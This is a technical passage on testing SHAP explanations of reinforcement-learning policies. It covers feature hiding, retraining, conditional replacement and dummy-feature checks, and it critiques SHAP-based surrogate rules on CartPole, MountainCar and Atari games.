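Engelhardt and colleagues offer two tentative explanations, that SHAP cannot handle interactions between features and that some environments carry a higher risk of sudden failure. The toppling robot shows that irreversible failure can break the link between importance and return even without interactions. An analyst could test whether this happens in Hopper by hiding a feature for ten steps and then restoring it. If the robot recovers after most of these interruptions, irreversible failure is not the main cause.

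### Backups and combinations

The claim about interactions needs some care, because Shapley values do include them. They divide the effect of a combination among its members, whereas hiding one feature at a time doesn't. Suppose that an agent earns a return of 100 if it has enough information and 0 otherwise. The two features may be backups for each other, or the agent may need both:

| | Either feature is enough | Both are necessary |
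|---|---|---|
| Return with neither | 0 | 0 |
| Return with one | 100 | 0 |
| Return with both | 100 | 100 |
| Loss from hiding one | 0 | 100 |
| Shapley value of each for the return | 50 | 50 |

The two columns have the same Shapley values but very different losses. In general, hiding feature $i$ alone measures $v(F)-v(F\setminus\{i\})$, which is only one term in the Shapley formula, with a weight of 1/8 for Swimmer's eight features. Even exact Shapley values for the return would therefore not correlate perfectly with the losses that Engelhardt and colleagues measured, so not all of the mismatch is due to SHAP.

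Hopper resembles the right-hand column. If hiding any one of its 11 features lowered the return as much as hiding all of them, each feature would receive one-eleventh of the total loss. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (2020) describes a similar case in which every feature receives an equal share of the output, regardless of its value. This happens, for example, when the output is the product of independent features that each average zero, because the expected output stays at zero until all of them are known.

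The left-hand column matches a result from Engelhardt and colleagues, who found that hiding several features together often ruined the agent's performance, even if hiding each of them alone had done little harm. So if five sensors are each harmless to hide alone, the robot may still need some of them. Testing every pair of features takes 28 combinations for Swimmer and 351 for Ant. At 100 episodes per pair, Ant would need 35,100 episodes. Testing only the set that the engineer plans to remove takes fewer episodes.

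### Swimmer without its tip angle

An average return can also obscure large differences between episodes. For most of Swimmer's features, hiding the feature led to very consistent returns, but without the angle of the front tip, episodes either went very well or failed. Engelhardt and colleagues explain that to swim, the robot has to move its rear rotor to the opposite side from the front tip. Without the angle, the policy still receives the tip's angular velocity, but this is zero at both ends of the swing, so it doesn't indicate which side the tip is on. The robot keeps swimming if the rotor moves to the correct side and otherwise comes to a complete standstill.

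The share of failed episodes should appear alongside the average return, because the average alone doesn't distinguish failure in some episodes from a slowdown in all of them. If hiding one feature made half the episodes return 350 and the other half 0, the average would be 175. Hiding another feature might slow the robot to a return of 175 in every episode. A plot of average return against importance would show both features at the same height, but an operator would want to know which one caused failures.

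### Retraining Hopper without a feature

To find out whether every feature is essential to the task or only to this agent, Engelhardt and colleagues trained new Hopper agents without one of the features, which they set to zero during both training and evaluation.

The original agent averaged about 3,660 with all its features. None of the new agents reached that level, but most earned at least around 3,000, or 82 per cent of the original average. The exceptions were the agents without the thigh angle, the torso angle or the angular velocity of the foot. So a new agent can largely do without most of the features that the original agent needed.

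The new agents' returns had a correlation of 0.205 with the original agent's feature importance. Engelhardt and colleagues say no correlation should be expected, because the importance values were calculated for a policy that learned with every feature available. The estimate is also imprecise because there are only 11 features, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to 0.72.

This experiment replaces the feature with zero, while the main experiment uses its average. The difference matters less for a new agent, which receives the same number at every step and can learn to work around it, than for an intact policy, which may react very differently to the two numbers, especially if the feature is torso height. A more serious limitation is that the results include no spread across training seeds, so a return of 2,500 without the torso angle could reflect the missing angle or an unlucky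 training run.

### Averages, matching states and retraining

Averaging, conditional replacement and retraining can give different answers because they test different things:

| Method | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Averaging | How much return does this policy lose if a sensor sticks at its average? | The policy may receive impossible states |
| Conditional replacement | How much return does this policy lose if it has to act on what the other features reveal? | Requires the state distribution |
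| Retraining | How well can a new agent learn the task without the feature? | Tests a different policy |

Replacing a feature with its average is the simplest test to run, but if the return drops, it is hard to tell whether it dropped because the feature mattered or because the altered input is unlike the training data. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) explains this problem for classifiers. In LunarLander, for example, two features are 1 when a leg touches the ground and 0 when it doesn't, so the average of either one is a fraction that the policy never received in training.

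Conditional replacement avoids this problem. Beechey and colleagues outline a sampling method for estimating how much a feature contributes to the return from one state. Whenever the agent reaches that state, the analyst draws another state that matches the known features and has the agent take the action the policy would choose there. Comparing returns over many episodes, with and without the feature among the known ones, gives an estimate of its contribution. The method needs the distribution of matching states for every set of known features, which Beechey and colleagues call "not trivial" to learn.

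With continuous actions, it also matters whether the analyst draws one matching state or averages the action over all of them. Suppose that Swimmer's rear rotor needs a torque of 0.9 if the tip is on the left and −0.9 if it is on the right, and that the side can't be inferred from the other features. The average torque is 0, which leaves the rotor idle. Drawing one state gives a torque of 0.9 or −0.9, which is correct half the time. The two methods would lead to different returns, so a report should specify which one was used.

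The outcome Shapley values introduced earlier combine such tests over all sets of features. *BXRL* (2026) points out that these values measure only how useful a feature's information is for making good decisions. A feature can strongly affect what happens in the environment and still receive a value of zero. For example, if a vehicle should always accelerate fully, the slope of the road affects its speed but not its best action.

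Retraining has a longer history in supervised learning. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018) proposed ROAR (RemOve And Retrain), which replaces the pixels that an explanation ranks highest with an average value, retrains the classifier on the altered images and measures the loss of accuracy. Accuracy fell far more without retraining than with it, which suggests that much of the loss without retraining came from unfamiliar inputs. The paper acknowledges that the retrained model is not the one that the explanation described.

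A retrained model can also compensate for the features it has lost. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) applied ROAR to KernelSHAP and integrated gradients, removing between 10 and 100 per cent of the features. The error rose almost linearly for both methods, so removing the supposedly most important features first made little difference. One explanation in the paper is that other features could stand in for most of those removed. Most of the Hopper agents may have recovered for a similar reason, although nobody has tested whether they inferred the missing feature or learned to move differently.

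*Explaining Imitation Learning through Frames* (2023) applies a test like ROAR to policies that learn by copying demonstrations. It removes some frames from the demonstrations, retrains the policy and measures its return. The paper recommends retraining several models for each removal, which matters even more in reinforcement learning because returns can vary widely between seeds.

Another approach searches directly for features that preserve the return. *Leveraging Reward Consistency for Interpretable Feature Discovery in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) trains a second system to highlight parts of the screen while matching the original policy's reward rather than each of its actions. In a driving game, the highlighted areas fitted the reward for keeping to the right side of the lane and the penalty for driving on grass. The preserved reward is good evidence that the highlighted areas are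 sufficient for success, but they may not be necessary, since other areas might contain the same information.

Which test to use depends on the decision being made. An engineer designing the next robot who wants to save the cost of a sensor should retrain the policy without it. An engineer worried that the sensor will fail in an existing robot should feed the policy the readings a failed sensor would produce. Measuring how much the intact policy relies on the sensor's information requires conditional replacement instead.

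### Tests with a known answer

An analyst can first try the whole procedure on a case where the correct SHAP values are known. Nobody knows the correct values for a large agent, so hiding features from it can't show whether its SHAP values are right.

Small environments, such as the gridworlds and the eight-feature Mastermind game from earlier sections, allow exact calculation. They can also include cases designed to expose faulty procedures. At the junction where both routes are equally long, for example, the road sign should have high importance for the action, but hiding it should not change the return. If a procedure shows a loss of return there, it has a fault, such as using too few episodes.

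Even when an environment is too large to compute exact Shapley values for every feature, some of those values may still be known. *Approximating Shapley Explanations in Reinforcement Learning* shows an explanation from a Mastermind game with 36 features, which is too many for exact computation. The board has six rows, and the agent has made four guesses. The estimated values for the empty rows are close to zero, which Beechey and Şimşek take as a sign that the method gives irrelevant features no credit. This is a sound test for the sixth row, which is empty whenever the agent has to act, so its features never vary and their exact values are zero. But an empty fifth row shows that the agent has made no more than four guesses, so the exact values of its features need not be zero.

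The same example shows why a plausible explanation is weaker evidence than a known answer. The four guesses were AACA, CCCC, CBCC and BCCC. Beechey and Şimşek describe the first as redundant and see its neutral value as evidence of sensible play. But the clues for the other three leave two possible codes, CCBC and CCCB. The clue for AACA, one letter in the right place and none in the wrong place, rules out CCBC, so the guess isn't redundant. Its neutral value could still be correct for another reason, for instance if the policy always tries CCCB before CCBC.

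#### Adding a feature that the policy cannot use

On a large agent, the analyst can add a feature whose correct SHAP value is known. A small wrapper around the policy accepts one extra number, discards it and passes the rest of the input to the network. *AttributionLab* (2023) calls such an input a dummy feature. The dummy axiom, the counterpart of nullity for a model's features, requires its SHAP value to be zero.

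Marginal replacement meets this requirement even if the extra number copies a real feature. Conditional replacement may not meet it when the number is a copy, as *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) confirms, so with conditional replacement the analyst should use fresh random numbers unrelated to the state. A copy is still useful as a second check, because conditional replacement should give the copy and the original equal credit.

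This test can detect sampling error but not the effects of a poor background. For any set of features, adding the dummy leaves the output KernelSHAP computes for each background row unchanged, so an unsuitable or small background affects the results with and without the dummy equally and cancels out. Swimmer with a ninth feature has 512 feature sets, and the default budget covers them all, so the dummy would receive zero even with a poor background. In Ant, where KernelSHAP samples the sets, a dummy with a value of 0.03 would suggest that real features with values around 0.03 are also hard to distinguish from zero. The analyst first needs to switch off the default ten-feature limit, or the software may set the dummy to zero simply because it is weak.

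The dummy also provides a baseline for the return. Hiding it can't affect the agent, so any difference in return comes from chance variation between episodes. The Ant agent's returns have a spread of ±810, so the difference between two averages of 100 episodes has a standard error of about 115. A drop of less than 230, or about 4 per cent of the return, could easily be chance. Even with that threshold, roughly one of 27 features that don't affect the return would show a larger difference by chance.

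If a useless feature is present during training, the policy may learn to respond to it. *MDP Playground* (2019), a set of simple test environments, can add irrelevant dimensions to a control task while keeping two relevant ones. The extra dimensions interfered with learning, and agents performed worse.

*Discovering What You Can Control* (2026) reports a similar effect on larger control tasks. It adds 6, 50 or 100 distractors to the agent's observation without changing the true state, the rewards or the dynamics. Some distractors imitate the scale and rhythm of the robot's own sensors, and others drift along with the reward. The return of agents that observed everything fell as the number of distractors grew. This doesn't prove that the final policies reacted to the distractors, since the distractors may also have slowed learning. But if a policy does react to one, a SHAP value above zero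 is correct, even though the distractor is useless for the task. To check, the analyst can change only the distractor and see whether the action changes.

Data whose informative features are known in advance can also test the evaluation method. *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* created a dataset with 16 features, only four of them informative. With retraining, ROAR correctly identified a ranking as poor when it put uninformative features first. A comparable test for agents could add 12 distractors to a task with four real features, then check whether both the SHAP ranking and the hiding experiment recover the four. The original dataset was supervised, so the same design may not work for a policy whose states depend on its actions.

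### Simpler policies built from SHAP values

Some researchers use SHAP values to build a simple copy of the policy, called a surrogate, and compare its return with the original's. Li, Siddique and Cao (2025) introduced one such method, now known as SILVER, in *From Explainability to Interpretability*. They tested it on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart, and MountainCar, where a car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley.

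For each trained agent, SILVER works as follows:

1. Collect states that the agent visits, and calculate the SHAP values of all the features in each one.
2. Use k-means to sort the lists of SHAP values into as many groups as there are actions.
3. Find points on the boundary between two groups, and look up the states they came from.
4. Fit a straight-line rule to those states. One side of the line means one action, and the other side means the other.

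For a CartPole agent trained with DQN, the result was

$$f=-0.5x-0.687\dot x-1.09\theta-\dot\theta-0.018,$$

where $x$ is the cart's position, $\theta$ the pole's angle, and the dots mark their velocities. If $f$ is positive, the cart goes left, and otherwise right. When the pole leans right by 0.05 and everything else is zero, $f$ is about −0.07, so the cart moves right to get under the pole.

The surrogates of all three CartPole agents earned the maximum return of 500 in 10 test episodes, which shows that a very simple rule can balance the pole. These returns are weak evidence that the rule describes the original network, because any policy that keeps the pole up earns 500, even if it often pushes in a different direction from the network.

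In MountainCar, the surrogates of the PPO and A2C agents earned higher returns than the originals, and the DQN surrogate earned a slightly lower return. Li and colleagues present the improvement as an advantage, which it is for someone who only needs a good controller. But it is a warning sign for someone using the surrogate to explain the original agent, because a surrogate that chose the same action as the original in every state would earn the same return.

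Two of the published MountainCar rules would also fail in the standard environment. For PPO, the rule is $f=0.35x-\dot x-0.3$, and the car goes left if $f$ is positive. The position never exceeds 0.6 and the speed never exceeds 0.07, so $f$ is at most 0.21 + 0.07 − 0.3 = −0.02. The car would therefore always push right, but its engine is too weak to climb the hill that way. The A2C rule has the same fault. Either the rules apply to rescaled features, which the paper doesn't mention, or the table contains an error. The DQN rule makes sense, because it pushes the car roughly in the direction it is already moving.

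It is also unclear how much the SHAP values contribute. With two actions coded as numbers, SHAP's efficiency property means that each state's values add up to one of two totals, so the total alone reveals the action. The analyst could have found the action more easily by running the policy. A fair comparison would fit the same straight-line rule to an equal number of states chosen without SHAP. Li and colleagues didn't make this comparison or measure how often the surrogate and the original policy chose the same action.

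#### Agreement and performance on Atari games

In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) measured agreement. They extended SILVER to the Atari games Ms. Pac-Man and Road Runner, using a network that compresses the screen into 16 numbers. With more than two actions, a state near several groups has no obvious label, so they labeled each boundary state with the action the original policy took there. They then fit a decision tree, a linear regression or a logistic regression.

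The training sets contain one boundary state for each pair of actions, which gives 36 states for the nine actions in Ms. Pac-Man and 153 for the 18 in Road Runner. These sets are very small for copying a policy. The linear regression also treats action codes as quantities, so an output of 6.37 becomes action 6, although neighbouring codes need not represent similar actions.

High agreement with the original agent did not guarantee a high return. In Ms. Pac-Man, the logistic regression for the PPO agent chose the same action as the original in 82.9 per cent of states but performed poorly. In Road Runner, the decision tree for the DQN agent agreed in only 54.7 per cent of states but outperformed the original. Both results are consistent with the toppling robot example, where the return depended on which actions changed and not just on how many. Qian and Zhao conclude that agreement doesn't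 reflect how well a model performs the task.

Agreement between the surrogate and the agent also needs a baseline. If the agent chooses one action in 80 per cent of states, a rule that always chooses that action will agree with the agent 80 per cent of the time without explaining anything. The analyst should also measure agreement in the states that the surrogate visits when it acts alone, because its mistakes can build up there.

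Qian and Zhao asked 30 people with training in reinforcement learning to work out which action a decision tree would choose in Ms. Pac-Man. The researchers scored the answers against the tree's choices, not the original agent's, so the task tests whether people can follow the tree. The tree's rules check unnamed features against thresholds, for example whether feature 12 is below 14,173, and Qian and Zhao acknowledge that these features have no clear meaning.

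A surrogate is more useful when the analyst uses it to predict how the original agent will behave. If the cart's position, across its usual range, has almost no influence on the actions a surrogate's rule chooses, hiding the position from the original network should rarely change that network's actions. The analyst can test this on new episodes by recording both the changed actions and the return. If the original agent fails without a feature that the surrogate ignores, the surrogate may still perform the task, but it does so differently from the agent.
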